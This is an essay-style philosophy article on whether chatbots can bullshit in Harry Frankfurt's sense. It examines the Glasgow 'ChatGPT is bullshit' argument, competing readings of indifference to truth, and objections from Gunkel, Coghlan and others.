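# Whether bullshitting requires the capacity to care about truth, and whether a system without goals can do it

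## Frankfurt's account of bullshitting and the puzzle that machines pose

In philosophy, bullshitting is speaking without concern for whether what one says is true. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the everyday word this narrower meaning in *On bullshit* (1988), an essay first published in 1986, reprinted in a 1988 volume of his papers, and reissued in 2005 as a bestselling book. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, philosophers and computer scientists have applied the word to the text that chatbots produce. The bullshitters Frankfurt described were all people, who can care about the truth but sometimes don't. It is less clear what not caring would mean for a program, a question he had no reason to consider.

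### The liar and the bullshitter

Frankfurt distinguishes lying from bullshitting, though both misrepresent something. On Frankfurt's account, the liar tries to put a particular falsehood at a particular place in somebody's beliefs. To do that, he needs a view about what is true there and about the related truths that might expose him, so he has to keep track of the facts. The bullshitter, who has no such constraint, says whatever suits his purpose and is ready to make up the surrounding facts too if they are inconvenient. Frankfurt writes that the liar defies the authority of the truth, while the bullshitter "pays no attention to it at all".

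Suppose a politician visits a town he knows nothing about and tells the crowd that its people make it what it is. For all he knows, the town may owe everything to a copper mine, and he will use the same sentence at the next stop. A rival who knows that the town lives off the mine also credits the people, because he plans to close the mine and doesn't want anyone to think about it. The rival is lying because he chose his sentence based on what he knows about the town, while the first politician is bullshitting because he would have said it whether or not it was true.

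Suppose also that the people really did make the town what it is. The visitor's sentence is then true, but it is still bullshit because he came to say it in the same way. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing and is wrong because of how it was made. We therefore cannot determine whether a speaker bullshits from how often he is right.

Frankfurt's central example is a remark Fania Pascal made to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whom she knew in Cambridge in the 1930s. She was recovering from having her tonsils out when he called, and she told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He replied, disgusted, that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt grants that this reaction, if it happened that way, was absurdly intolerant. But as Wittgenstein hears it, Pascal has described how things are without trying to get the description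 right. She isn't lying, because she does feel bad, and she hasn't made a careless mistake. Frankfurt takes this "indifference to how things really are" to be the essence of bullshit.

He also thinks that it does more damage than lying. Honest people and liars both keep track of the facts, though for opposite purposes, whereas someone who bullshits a great deal may lose the habit of attending to them. He thinks there is so much bullshit because people often have to speak, or get the chance to speak, about more than they know. He was thinking of public life, and of citizens who feel obliged to have an opinion on everything, but his explanation may also apply to programs built to answer whatever anyone types.

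### Four conditions, and what they take for granted

Andreas Stokke, a philosopher at Uppsala, condensed the account in 2018 into four conditions, which Sarah Fisher quotes in a 2024 paper on language models:

1. The bullshitter is indifferent to whether what she says is true or false.
2. She is indifferent to what her audience believes.
3. She intends to hide from her audience that she is bullshitting.
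4. An act of bullshitting cannot also be a lie.

Philosophers have offered counterexamples to every one of these, and Frankfurt himself gave up the fourth. *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025) quotes a passage about advertisers that he wrote about two decades after the essay. He presumes that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring what the truth is, and so they bullshit, but if they happen to know that a product is bad and praise it anyway, they are also lying. Stokke and Fallis add the case of a Fourth of July orator who has researched George Washington's life and firmly believes the cherry tree story is false. She tells it anyway to look patriotic, and would have told it for the same reason had she believed it. She is both lying and bullshitting, since a person can know that something is false without caring that it is.

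The third condition requires a hidden aim. The visiting politician wants the crowd to think he means what he says about them. In one passage, Frankfurt treats this kind of concealment as the only indispensable mark of the bullshitter, who misrepresents "what he is up to". Elsewhere, as in Pascal's remark about the dog, a lack of concern for truth seems to be enough for bullshit.

All four conditions describe an act. The word "bullshit" can also refer to the speech or text the act produces, so it helps to use "bullshitting" for the act and "bullshit" for the product. Frankfurt gives a reason for starting with the act when he discusses humbug, which he treats as a politer word for much the same thing. He argues that if humbug requires an intention to deceive, then whether a remark is humbug depends at least partly on the speaker's state of mind, and the words alone cannot settle it. The same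 is true of lies. The act and the product ordinarily occur together, but an aide who sincerely believes the politician's line about the townspeople and copies it into a newsletter may be passing on bullshit without bullshitting.

The conditions also use terms from the philosophy of mind and language. An attitude is a mental state directed at a content, such as believing that it will rain or wanting it to rain. An intention is the attitude of being set on doing something or bringing it about. An agent is something that acts on its own goals and beliefs. A speech act is what someone does in saying something, such as promising, apologising or asserting. To assert a claim is to put it forward as true. A sentence is truth-apt if it can be true or false. "The mine closed in May" is truth-apt, but "Close the mine" is not.

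In these terms, Stokke's third condition requires an intention, and his first assumes a speaker who says something that can be true or false. It is disputed whether the indifference in the first two conditions is an attitude or only the lack of one. The answer made little practical difference when humans were the only candidates for bullshitting, because human speakers have attitudes anyway.

### How a chatbot produces its text

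Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, applied Frankfurt's account to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). The comparison was not new. When the linguist Mark Liberman wrote about the paper in a Language Log post of the same title, several readers replied that they or others had been making the point for a year or more. The paper turned the comparison into an argument with definitions, starting from how ChatGPT produces text.

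ChatGPT is built around a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of a word. After "The capital of France is", the model might give "Paris" a probability of 95 per cent and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. It picks one of the most likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. Raising the temperature makes the text more varied and, according to Hicks, Humphries and Slater, more likely to contain falsehoods.

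The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text, which for ChatGPT included billions of pages from the internet, and have it predict the next token at each point. They then adjust the model's internal numbers so that the actual next token would have scored higher. "Paris" scores higher than "Berlin" because people have written it after those words far more often, mostly because it is true. Truth therefore affects the probabilities indirectly, through what people tend to write. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a piece the three philosophers wrote for a general audience in Scientific American, stresses that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. They mention a lawyer who used ChatGPT in 2023 to research a legal brief and cited cases that did not exist. An invented case with a plausible name and the correct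 citation format can be a likely continuation of a legal brief.

In the next stage, post-training, people grade or compare the model's answers, or a program checks them where it can, as with a sum or computer code. The developers then adjust the model again to make answers like those that scored well more likely. This turns a program that will continue any text into an assistant that replies to questions. It also means that the finished model's probabilities no longer simply track what people tend to write next. Improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report. "Hallucinations", or falsehoods that a model presents as fact, have become less common, according to a press release for the same report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging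 Risks*. The fake citations of 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how often current chatbots go wrong, although Frankfurt's test for bullshit does not depend on how often a speaker is wrong.

Many chatbots can also consult a search engine or a database. Hicks, Humphries and Slater, writing about the systems of 2023, were unimpressed by this because the model writes its query token by token, as it writes everything else, and then treats the results as more text to build on.

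### The argument that chatbots bullshit

A program without mental states is an awkward candidate for Frankfurt's account. It seems to have no concern for truth at all, which makes it look like a very pure bullshitter. Yet it could not intend to deceive anyone about what it was up to, and so it would fail Stokke's third condition. Hicks, Humphries and Slater deal with this by dividing the concept. They doubt that the third condition fits even Frankfurt's own examples, since it is hard to believe that Pascal meant to deceive Wittgenstein about her knowledge of run-over dogs. They propose these definitions instead:

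- Bullshit in general is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth.
- Hard bullshit is bullshit that a speaker produces with the intention of misleading the audience about the speaker's agenda.
- Soft bullshit is bullshit that a speaker produces without that intention.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, its design directs them at producing convincing text, which is a different aim from producing accurate text, even if true sentences are often convincing. In both cases, it is indifferent to the truth of its output. The paper also defends, more tentatively, the claim that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, which depends on whether its function of imitating human speech can count as an intention.

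The short version in Scientific American is that bullshitters do not care whether what they say is true, that ChatGPT and its peers "cannot care", and that they are therefore bullshit machines, even when what they say is true. As it stands this proves too much. A rock cannot care about anything either, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater agree that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter. The difference they point to is that ChatGPT produces text, and looks as though it performs speech acts independently of its designers and users. With that added, the argument runs as follows:

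1. Bullshitting is speaking with indifference to whether what one says is true.
2. Whatever cannot care about the truth is indifferent to it.
3. A chatbot cannot care about anything, and so it cannot care about the truth.
4. A chatbot speaks.
5. Therefore a chatbot bullshits.

The conclusion follows from the four premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, published in Times Higher Education, says that the Glasgow claim "swept academia" and that it rests on a misunderstanding of both the philosophy and the technology.

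Premise 1 leaves out the hidden aim, so readers who treat Frankfurt's remark about what the bullshitter is up to as a requirement will say that the premise describes something broader than bullshitting. Premise 2 relies on indifference being only the absence of caring. If indifference is instead a stance towards the question of truth, or a failing in something that could have cared, something unable to care about truth cannot be indifferent to it.

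Some people who study these systems dispute premise 3. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a technical paper that proposes a measure of indifference to truth in language models, treats AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that they cannot care about anything. The paper contrasts its view with that of Bergstrom, who attributes the relevant intent to the designers and denies that AI has beliefs in any meaningful sense.

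Premise 4 is open to question, although it seems the least controversial because people talk to chatbots all day and get answers. If speaking means performing speech acts, and speech acts require intentions, a chatbot that lacks intentions does not speak. The philosophy paper *Chatbot apologies* (2025) accepts part of this argument, holding that chatbots cannot make genuine assertions.

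## Whether indifference is an attitude or only the lack of one

Hicks, Humphries and Slater claim that ChatGPT cannot care about the truth, and infer from this that it is indifferent to the truth. "Indifferent" can mean simply not caring, as when we say that the sea is indifferent to the sailors who drown in it. It can also describe an attitude, as when we say that a friend is indifferent to opera, which usually means that she could have liked it but doesn't. Whether a chatbot can bullshit depends a good deal on which of these senses Frankfurt's account requires.

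### Three readings

On the absence reading, being indifferent to truth means not caring about it, so anything that cannot care is indifferent. Hicks, Humphries and Slater rely on this reading when they write that ChatGPT meets one of Frankfurt's criteria "as a matter of conceptual necessity", because it can't care about anything. Similarly, according to the University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, philosophers who accuse AI of bullshitting point out how much the output of current language models sounds like a lack of concern for truth. If the absence reading is right and chatbots care about nothing, they are indifferent to truth however accurate they become.

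On the capacity reading, only something that can care about truth can be indifferent to it. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* says that to disregard the truth, "you also have to be able to regard it". Its example is a used-car salesman who promises a customer that a car has new brake linings without knowing whether it does. The salesman can tell the difference between reporting a fact and making one up, but the columnist thinks a language model cannot. A chatbot that cannot care about truth would therefore not be indifferent to it, even if it made up everything it said.

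On the attitude reading, indifference requires more than a lack of concern for truth, because the speaker must understand the question of truth and set it aside. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"*, an essay on a Springer Nature community site, describes Frankfurt's bullshitters as people who have beliefs but "choose to be indifferent to truth". *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit*, on the same site, likewise holds that Frankfurt's account presupposes a speaker who adopts a posture towards truth. It concludes that attributing indifference to something that isn't an agent is a category mistake, like calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output. To be indifferent in this sense, a chatbot would need to understand that its sentences can be true or false and make something like a decision not to care which they are.

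An old model for the capacity reading is Aristotle's distinction between merely lacking something and being deprived of it. In the *Categories*, he says that we call a creature blind or toothless only if it lacks sight or teeth at a time when it would naturally have them. He calls this kind of lack a privation. A stone can't see, but it isn't blind, because stones don't naturally have sight. On the capacity reading, "indifferent" likewise applies only to the sort of thing that can care. The comparison is rough, because an indifferent person still has the ability to care, while a blind person has lost the ability to see.

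The stone example makes the right sort of subject look easier to identify than it is. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle also calls the mole deprived of sight, although he thinks that moles by nature don't see. The mole is deprived because it lacks what animals in general have, whereas a blind man lacks something he himself should have. A defender of the Glasgow paper could similarly argue that a chatbot might count as indifferent because it is a speaker and lacks the capacity to care about truth that speakers in general have. That would bring chatbots under the capacity reading without granting them any ability to care, but only if they are speakers.

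### The argument by cases

Hicks, Humphries and Slater support their verdict with an argument that is supposed to work whatever we think about the minds of machines:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it has none.
2. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they aim at convincing text, and so it does not intend to convey truths.
4. In both cases, it does not intend to convey truths.
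5. Therefore it is indifferent to the truth of its output.

They grant that a program that imitates people will pick up some of their accuracy. But they reply that human bullshitters are also more accurate than chance, because some truth makes bullshit convincing.

As it stands, 5 doesn't follow from 4. An ordinary liar doesn't intend to convey truths either, and she may care very much about what the truth is. This is easy to fix, since Hicks, Humphries and Slater also say that ChatGPT cannot care about hiding the truth. But a novelist who writes that a mine closed in May is neither informing her readers nor hiding anything from them, and she isn't bullshitting. The argument therefore has to be about sentences that someone puts forward as true. Jeremy Wyatt makes a similar point about questions in *Output first* (2026), a talk on language models and bullshit. Someone who asks a question doesn't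 care whether it is true, because questions are not true or false, but this doesn't make it a bullshit question. He therefore takes the Glasgow definition to be about assertions, although it is worded in terms of utterances.

A harder problem remains after these repairs. If ChatGPT has intentions, it aims at something other than truth, like the politician who tells every town that its people make it what it is. If it has no intentions, it aims at nothing. For "indifferent" to mean the same in both cases, it must apply to a system without intentions, and only the absence reading, of the three, permits that. On the capacity reading, premise 2 does not support the conclusion. Premise 3 might, provided that anything able to aim at convincing people could also aim at informing them. So a reader who holds the capacity reading has a better case against ChatGPT if he thinks it has intentions than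 if he thinks it has none.

### Rocks, pens and speaking clocks

The most familiar objection to the view that indifference is only the lack of an attitude is that a rock cannot care about truth, yet it is not a bullshitter. Hicks, Humphries and Slater raise this objection themselves and add that a book can contain bullshit without being a bullshitter. They also imagine a student who uses a thesaurus to find impressive words for an essay, which may be bullshit, though nobody would blame the thesaurus for it.

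They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a pen or a dictionary, produces meaningful text of its own and appears to perform speech acts. It composes whole answers that neither its users nor its designers have chosen, whereas a pen writes nothing unless a person directs it. Its developers also built it to be convincing, which makes it effective at bullshit in a way that pens and dictionaries are not.

This does answer the rock counterexample to the absence reading without adding a condition. The reading's definition of bullshit already required a speaker and an utterance as well as indifference, so a rock can be indifferent to truth and still not bullshit, because it says nothing. But indifference then no longer distinguishes one mindless thing from another, since all of them have it, so whether something that cannot care is bullshitting depends entirely on whether it speaks.

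The speaking clock is a telephone service that gives callers the exact time in a recorded voice. It cannot care about anything, but it produces meaningful sentences that are true or false, and callers take them as information. If indifference to truth is only the lack of concern for it, the clock is as indifferent as ChatGPT. If producing such sentences also counts as speaking, the clock bullshits every time it correctly announces the time. I doubt anyone would accept this.

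There are two possible replies. The first is that the clock doesn't speak independently, because engineers fixed what it would say and they cared about getting it right. This reply depends on how independent a system is from its designers, and it leaves open how independent a chatbot is after its developers have trained it to give answers they approve of. The second is that the clock isn't indifferent in the relevant sense, because the time controls what it announces. I find this more natural, but it treats indifference as not being guided by the truth rather than not caring about it, and these are different, since the clock is guided by the time but cannot care about it.

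Hicks, Humphries and Slater say only that ChatGPT *looks* as if it performs speech acts, but a talking doll may look that way to a child. In Scientific American, they write more carefully that the word "bullshit" fits if we regard ChatGPT as conversing with us, which they allow may itself be a bit of a pretence. Some critics think that systems without intentions cannot say anything at all. If they are right, ChatGPT is no more a bullshitter than a rock is, even if indifference to truth is only a lack of concern for it.

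### What Frankfurt's wording supports

Much of Frankfurt's language describes indifference as a lack. The bullshitter "pays no attention" to the truth, and Pascal's remark about the dog shows a "lack of connection to a concern with truth". In a 2002 reply to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, Frankfurt treats being unconcerned with truth and being indifferent to the facts as the same mark of bullshit. He also considers the possibility that Pascal got her phrase from someone else and is repeating it "quite mindlessly", in which case she would hardly be taking a stance at all.

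Other phrases fit the absence reading badly. Frankfurt writes that Pascal's fault is that "she is not even trying", which we wouldn't say of a stone, and that she speaks without bothering to consider whether her description is accurate. He describes Wittgenstein as chiding her for mindlessness, which would be pointless if she were incapable of being more thoughtful. He says that the bullshitter ignores the demands of truth, and we normally speak of ignoring a demand only when it applies to the person ignoring it. He also worries that too much bullshitting may weaken a person's habit of attending to the facts, which can happen only if the person had that habit.

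Pascal's case also counts against the attitude reading. In Frankfurt's account, she never thought about whether her remark was accurate, so she can't have considered the question and set it aside. The visiting politician and the advertisers who spend a fortune testing slogans may well have done so. But if Pascal's remark is bullshit, as Frankfurt takes Wittgenstein to think, then bullshit doesn't require a deliberate stance.

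Frankfurt also applied the word "indifferent" to things without minds. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) mentions a sequence of causes "indifferent to our interests and wishes". That is the absence reading, though he may have meant it only as a figure of speech. A few pages earlier, he says that people who want to be more than members of an animal species cannot remain "passively indifferent" to their own feelings and desires, and there he is plainly thinking of creatures that could do otherwise.

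None of this settles what Frankfurt would have said about a chatbot. The human cases can count against the view that indifference is an attitude. But they can't settle whether bullshitting requires only a lack of concern for truth or also the capacity for that concern, because an adult who is awake and doesn't care whether a remark is true almost always could have cared. Both of these readings fit all of Frankfurt's bullshitters, and they differ only over things he never discussed as bullshitters.

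### What caring requires

Frankfurt had a theory of caring, which he developed for other purposes. *The importance of what we care about* (Frankfurt, 1982) treats what to care about as a subject separate from the theory of knowledge, which concerns what to believe, and from ethics, which concerns how to behave. A person who cares about something has invested himself in it, so that he stands to lose when it does badly and to gain when it does well, and he guides his conduct by it. Such guidance takes time, and someone who cared about a thing for only a moment would be hard to tell apart from someone acting on impulse.

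The Stanford lectures use a crumb to illustrate the difference between caring and wanting. I may want to flick a crumb off the table, and be willing to act on that desire, without flicking it mattering to me. If the desire vanished before I moved my hand, I wouldn't mind. When I care about something, I also want to go on wanting it. I regard it as a lapse if I let the desire slide, and I am disposed to revive it when it fades. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Frankfurt's *The Reasons of Love* reports his similar example of a man who wants an ice cream for the pleasure of eating it but does not care about eating it.

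On this theory, a speaker must meet at least three conditions to care about the truth of what it says. It must want its statements to be true, it must want to keep that desire, and it must remain the same speaker long enough for the desire to weaken and for the speaker to do something about it. Frankfurt believes that nonhuman animals and small children lack such attitudes to their own desires and act on whichever impulse is strongest, though he allows that they can be intelligent. An insect dodging a hand adjusts its flight continuously and effectively to the danger, but on his view it doesn't deliberate and cannot regard anything as a goal.

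If the capacity reading uses caring in this full sense, very few things can be indifferent to truth. A three-year-old who reports that there were a hundred dogs in the park is not bullshitting, because she cannot yet care in Frankfurt's way. That seems right to me. A language model that reliably gives correct answers would, like the insect, adjust effectively without caring. Even a model that in some sense wanted its answers to be true would have only the first of the three things caring involves.

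But *On bullshit* may not require so much. Suppose a tourist asks me the way to the station and I try to get it right. I may have no lasting commitment to truthfulness, and my concern for truth could be as brief as the wish to flick away the crumb. I am still not bullshitting the tourist, because the facts about the station guided what I said. If so brief a concern is enough for honest speech, then the capacity that indifference requires could be modest as well. It might be no more than an ability to adjust what one says to whether it is true. A four-year-old who corrects herself has that ability, and on this weaker version of the capacity reading, it is no longer obvious that a language model lacks it.

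In the lectures, Frankfurt also remarks that vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who did not and could not care about them because they did not know vitamins existed. It would be strange, though, to say that the Greeks were indifferent to vitamins. If that is right, not caring differs from being indifferent even in people, who can care about plenty of other things. Somebody who is indifferent to vitamins has heard of them. The example supports the capacity reading and shows that the capacity must be specific. A parrot may care about food or company and still be unable to care whether a sentence is true.

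In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), the American philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He meant this as a point about understanding. He argued that a reader can't follow even a simple story without grasping why shame, failure or danger matters to the people in it, and that only a being whose own life matters to it can grasp this. Like Frankfurt, he tied caring to having a stake in one's life as a continuing whole.

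Haugeland's claim that computers don't give a damn supports the Glasgow argument on the absence reading, since a computer that doesn't care about anything doesn't care about truth. On the capacity reading, the claim leads to the opposite conclusion, because computers that cannot care about anything cannot be indifferent to truth, and so cannot bullshit. Haugeland's reasons also create a difficulty for Hicks, Humphries and Slater. He thinks that something without cares doesn't understand language, so anyone who follows him in concluding that chatbots cannot care will find it harder to maintain that they speak.

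### One set of cases

The table applies the readings to a range of speakers and things. It shows only whether each is indifferent to truth, not whether it bullshits. The chatbot entry assumes, for the sake of argument, that chatbots cannot care.

| Case | Absence reading | Capacity reading | Attitude reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visiting politician, who knows he knows nothing about the town | Yes | Yes | Yes |
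| A tour guide who has never wondered whether his patter is true | Yes | Yes | No, unless a stance can be tacit |
| A sleep-talker who mumbles that the train is late | Yes | Yes, if a general ability is enough; no, if he must be able to use it at the time | No |
| A parrot that has learned to say "It's raining" | Yes | No | No |
| A program that prints random grammatical sentences | Yes | No | No |
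| A rock | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot | Yes | No | No |

The tour guide is the hardest case for the attitude reading. He learned his stories about the castle from the previous guide, and visitors like them. If a visitor asked whether the ghost of the duchess really walks on Fridays, he would laugh and carry on. Most people would call his stories bullshit. A defender of the attitude reading could reply that the laugh reveals a stance he had all along. Frankfurt allows that our responses to our own desires need not be "especially thoughtful, or even entirely overt". But if the guide can have a stance that he has never thought about and would show only if asked, having it is not very different from being able to care about the truth and not caring.

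The sleep-talker is a problem for the capacity reading. He can care about truth in the sense that a man with his eyes closed can see, but he isn't caring about it while he talks, so the definition seems to count him as indifferent. We could require that he be able to use the capacity at the time, or we could accept that he is indifferent but deny that he is really speaking, as the Glasgow paper does with the rock. Supporters of any reading can give the second reply, so the case doesn't favour the absence reading.

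The random sentence generator is more awkward for the absence reading. It prints "The mine closed in May" and then "The moon rents a bakery". Nobody chose these sentences, but each has a meaning. If we put the program behind a chat window and let it produce only sentences that suit the conversation, it will begin to look as though it performs speech acts. On the absence reading, the program was completely indifferent all along, and the only change is that its text is more convincing. Perhaps that is the change that matters, since convincing text is what misleads people, but then indifference doesn't explain why the chatbot bullshits and the crude generator doesn't.

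Hicks, Humphries and Slater have a practical reason for counting a mere lack of concern for truth as indifference. Frankfurt thinks indifference to truth is extremely dangerous because civilised life depends on respect for the difference between true and false, and they argue that the danger exists whether or not the speaker means to deceive anyone. It might also exist whether or not the speaker can care about truth, since a reader who relies on an invented court case is no better off because its source was incapable of caring. I think this is a good reason to warn people about the text but a weaker reason to say that the program bullshits, because we distinguish a contaminated well from a poisoner even when both make a village equally ill.

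### The objection that indifference misdescribes language models

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan made the capacity reading part of a wider attack in *Cut the crap* (2025), their reply to the Glasgow paper. According to Wyatt, they agree that language models sometimes produce bullshit, but object to explaining this by the process behind the text. They would rather look for faults in the text itself, such as falsity, exaggeration or shallowness. They give three reasons, all concerning indifference.

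One objection to calling language models indifferent to truth is that the comparison with human bullshitters makes them seem too much like people. A human who doesn't care whether a remark is true is still capable of caring, but it is highly contentious whether a language model is. Another is that developers train some models further for correctness, and those models appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Gunkel and Coghlan also object that, on the Glasgow account, everything a chatbot produces is bullshit. Wyatt illustrates this problem with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exists. In the other, Anthropic's chatbot Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that its author had missed. We would naturally call the list bullshit, but not the review.

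The complaint about selectivity is the easiest to answer. Frankfurt compares bullshit to counterfeit goods, and even a perfect copy is counterfeit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept the same consequence for bullshit. We may be reluctant to call the helpful review bullshit only because we use the word for bad text as well as for a way of speaking. Still, calling both the list and the review bullshit doesn't help a user decide which to trust.

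The best reply to the charge of humanising is that the absence reading attributes nothing to the model. We can say that ChatGPT doesn't care without treating it as a person, just as we can say that a stone doesn't see without treating it as an animal. Gunkel and Coghlan's point about human bullshitters counts against the Glasgow paper only if indifference requires the capacity to care, which the absence reading denies. This may be part of what Routledge (2025) has in mind in *Has the world gone botshit crazy* when he says that earlier replies, including theirs, meet the argument on its own terms only in part or not at all. He too rejects the argument, because he thinks it has implausible implications and conflicts with its own broader aims.

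The reply is sound, but it defends a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. "Bullshitter" is a word of blame that we apply to people, and it implies more than a lack of concern for truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater themselves object to the word "hallucination" partly because it makes chatbots seem human. In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) raise the same objection to "bullshit". They argue that chatbots neither hallucinate nor bullshit, "not even in a metaphorical sense", because the human mind is the wrong model for understanding a chatbot's mistakes.

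The point about training for correctness is the most fundamental, but a defender of the Glasgow paper can reply that being accurate isn't the same as caring about truth. A press officer might check every figure only because reporters will catch her mistakes, and she would stop if they stopped checking. Frankfurt's account allows for her, since he writes that the bullshitter pays no attention to the facts except where they bear on his "interest in getting away with what he says". A model whose training rewarded correct answers might be like her.

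This works because the press officer has an interest that explains both her accuracy and its limits. A model without goals has no such interest, so however accurate it is, the only reason left to call it indifferent is that it cannot care, which was equally true of the speaking clock. Someone who wants to keep the absence reading would do better to change what has to be absent, and say that a system is indifferent to truth to the extent that the truth doesn't guide what it says. This definition doesn't require a mind, and it allows a program to be indifferent on some topics and not on others, or to become less indifferent after further training.

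The revised version accepts Gunkel and Coghlan's worry about truth-tracking. But under this version, having no intention to convey truths no longer implies indifference to truth, because something that has no intentions and cannot care may still be guided by the truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater would then have to show ChatGPT's indifference from how its answers vary with the facts, and from what happens to those answers when a falsehood would please the user just as well, instead of inferring it from the kind of system ChatGPT is.

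## What the bullshitter does care about: the audience, the occasion and the conversation

Something other than the truth usually guides what a bullshitter says. Frankfurt thinks bullshitting is controlled by a motive that has nothing to do with how things are, so he denies that it is random talk. His Fourth of July orator praises a great and blessed country and its divinely guided founders because he wants the crowd to see him as a patriot who is proud of the nation's history and humble before God. He picks his phrases for that effect and doesn't care what the crowd believes about the founders.

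A bullshitter can therefore ignore the facts while paying close attention to the context, including the audience, the occasion and the question under discussion. The politician who tells every town that its people make it what it is wouldn't use the line at a funeral. If someone in the crowd asks him about the hospital, he will find something to say about it.

### What the motive explains

Frankfurt quotes a character in Eric Ambler's novel *Dirty Story* whose father taught him never to tell a lie when he could bullshit his way through. Someone who bullshits his way through keeps producing as much bullshit as the situation demands. In a job interview, he can invent whatever facts he needs, but he has to suit each answer to the question and to the interviewer's reactions. Frankfurt thinks bullshitting leaves more room for improvisation than lying does, and calls it more an art than a craft.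 He also describes advertisers who use market research, opinion polls and psychological tests to get every word right, but take no care over whether the words are true.

This is a problem for the second of Stokke's four conditions, that the bullshitter is indifferent to what her audience believes. It fits the orator only if we restrict it to beliefs about his subject, American history. But Stokke and Fallis imagine Louise, who wants to sell Tom an umbrella and knows he is going to Chicago. She tells him it is always raining there at that time of year, although she believes the opposite. Louise needs Tom to believe her, or he won't buy the umbrella. If she is bullshitting as well as lying, as many people will feel she is, then even the restricted condition fails, because she cares what Tom believes about her subject, the weather in Chicago.

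Bullshitting doesn't seem to require any particular motive. Frankfurt treats pretentiousness as a common reason for it but not an essential one, and he guesses that Fania Pascal only wanted to sound colourful or good-humoured when she compared herself to a run-over dog. Someone who chatters to fill a silence has even less of a purpose, but he still wants to fill it, and he keeps roughly to the topic. Without even that connection to the context, his talk would be babble, like the output of a program that prints random sentences.

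### Whether the bullshitter has to hide anything

According to Frankfurt, liars and bullshitters both pretend to be trying to tell the truth. The liar hides that he wants us to believe something false, while the bullshitter hides that he hardly cares whether what he says is true or false. This pretense is demanding because the visiting politician must intend the crowd to hold a belief about his own intentions, namely that he is trying to tell them the truth.

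Frankfurt's examples don't all meet this condition. Hicks, Humphries and Slater doubt that Pascal's remark does. Someone who uses a colourful phrase normally expects her listener to recognise it as one. But the example is weak evidence either way, because Frankfurt allows that Wittgenstein may have been joking. In *Bald-Faced Bullshit and Authoritarian Political Speech*, the philosophers Kenyon and Saul complain that this strange anecdote is the closest Frankfurt comes to a real case of bullshit as he defines it.

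Advertising is a better test, since Frankfurt counts it among the classic paradigms of bullshit. A toothpaste company may well hide that it doesn't care whether nine in ten dentists recommend its product. But it doesn't hide its indifference when its slogan promises a smile that will change your life, because viewers know that the company wants to sell toothpaste and that nobody checked whether the promise is true.

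The best evidence for the concealment condition comes from the bull session, an informal conversation in which people try out thoughts about religion, politics or sex to hear how they sound. Concern for truth only loosely constrains what they say, but Frankfurt distinguishes this from bullshit because nobody pretends that people's statements match their beliefs. However, the participants have also agreed, in effect, not to put claims forward as true, and that alone could explain why they aren't bullshitting.

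To separate these explanations, we need a speaker who puts a claim forward as true, doesn't care whether it is, and makes no effort to hide this. Kenyon and Saul (2022) think Boris Johnson was such a speaker. In June 2019, when Johnson was campaigning to become prime minister, an interviewer asked what he did in his free time. He hesitated, then said he made model buses out of old wooden crates and painted happy passengers on them. Kenyon and Saul believe he made this up without caring whether anyone would take it seriously. They infer this from his halting delivery and the oddness of the hobby, so the example depends on that inference.

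They also discuss Donald Trump's claim to the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, that the United States had a trade deficit with Canada. Trump later said in a speech, with reporters present, that he had made the claim with no idea whether it was true. His admission makes this an unusually clear case of indifference to truth, but a less clear case of open indifference, since Trudeau heard the claim before the admission.

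Kenyon and Saul call open bullshitting "bald-faced", by analogy with bald-faced lies, which speakers tell knowing that the audience sees through them. They also find a tension in Frankfurt's essay. He opens by observing that everyone knows there is a great deal of bullshit, but later says that bullshitters necessarily hide what they are doing. If getting caught did bullshitters serious harm, they would have good reason to hide it, but then bullshit shouldn't be so obviously common. Kenyon and Saul think that getting caught often does little harm, and that some speakers gain from being seen to bullshit.

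Frankfurt's condition may be worth keeping in a weaker form. Whitcomb points out in *Bullshit Questions* that people can misrepresent themselves without trying to deceive anyone. For example, a former president might keep posing as concerned with the truth while knowing that nobody listening is fooled, and he would still be misrepresenting what he is up to. This weaker condition also handles the bull session, because the participants don't present themselves as trying to be accurate.

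If bullshitting requires an intention to deceive, a system without attitudes cannot do it. If it requires only misrepresentation, a confident answer in complete sentences might misrepresent the system as having looked into the matter, whether or not the system has attitudes. It would still be unclear whether the system was misrepresenting itself or only its text was misleading.

### Speakers who are careful with the truth

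The American philosopher Thomas Carson disputed the condition that most people regard as the core of the account, indifference to truth. He argued that an evasive speaker can bullshit while caring very much that every sentence is true. Suppose a moderator asks a candidate whether she would close the local mine. She doesn't want to say, so she replies that mining has shaped the valley for a century, that four hundred families depend on it, and that any decision will affect both jobs and the river. Her staff have checked each claim because the newspapers will check them too. Many viewers will still think she was bullshitting to avoid the question.

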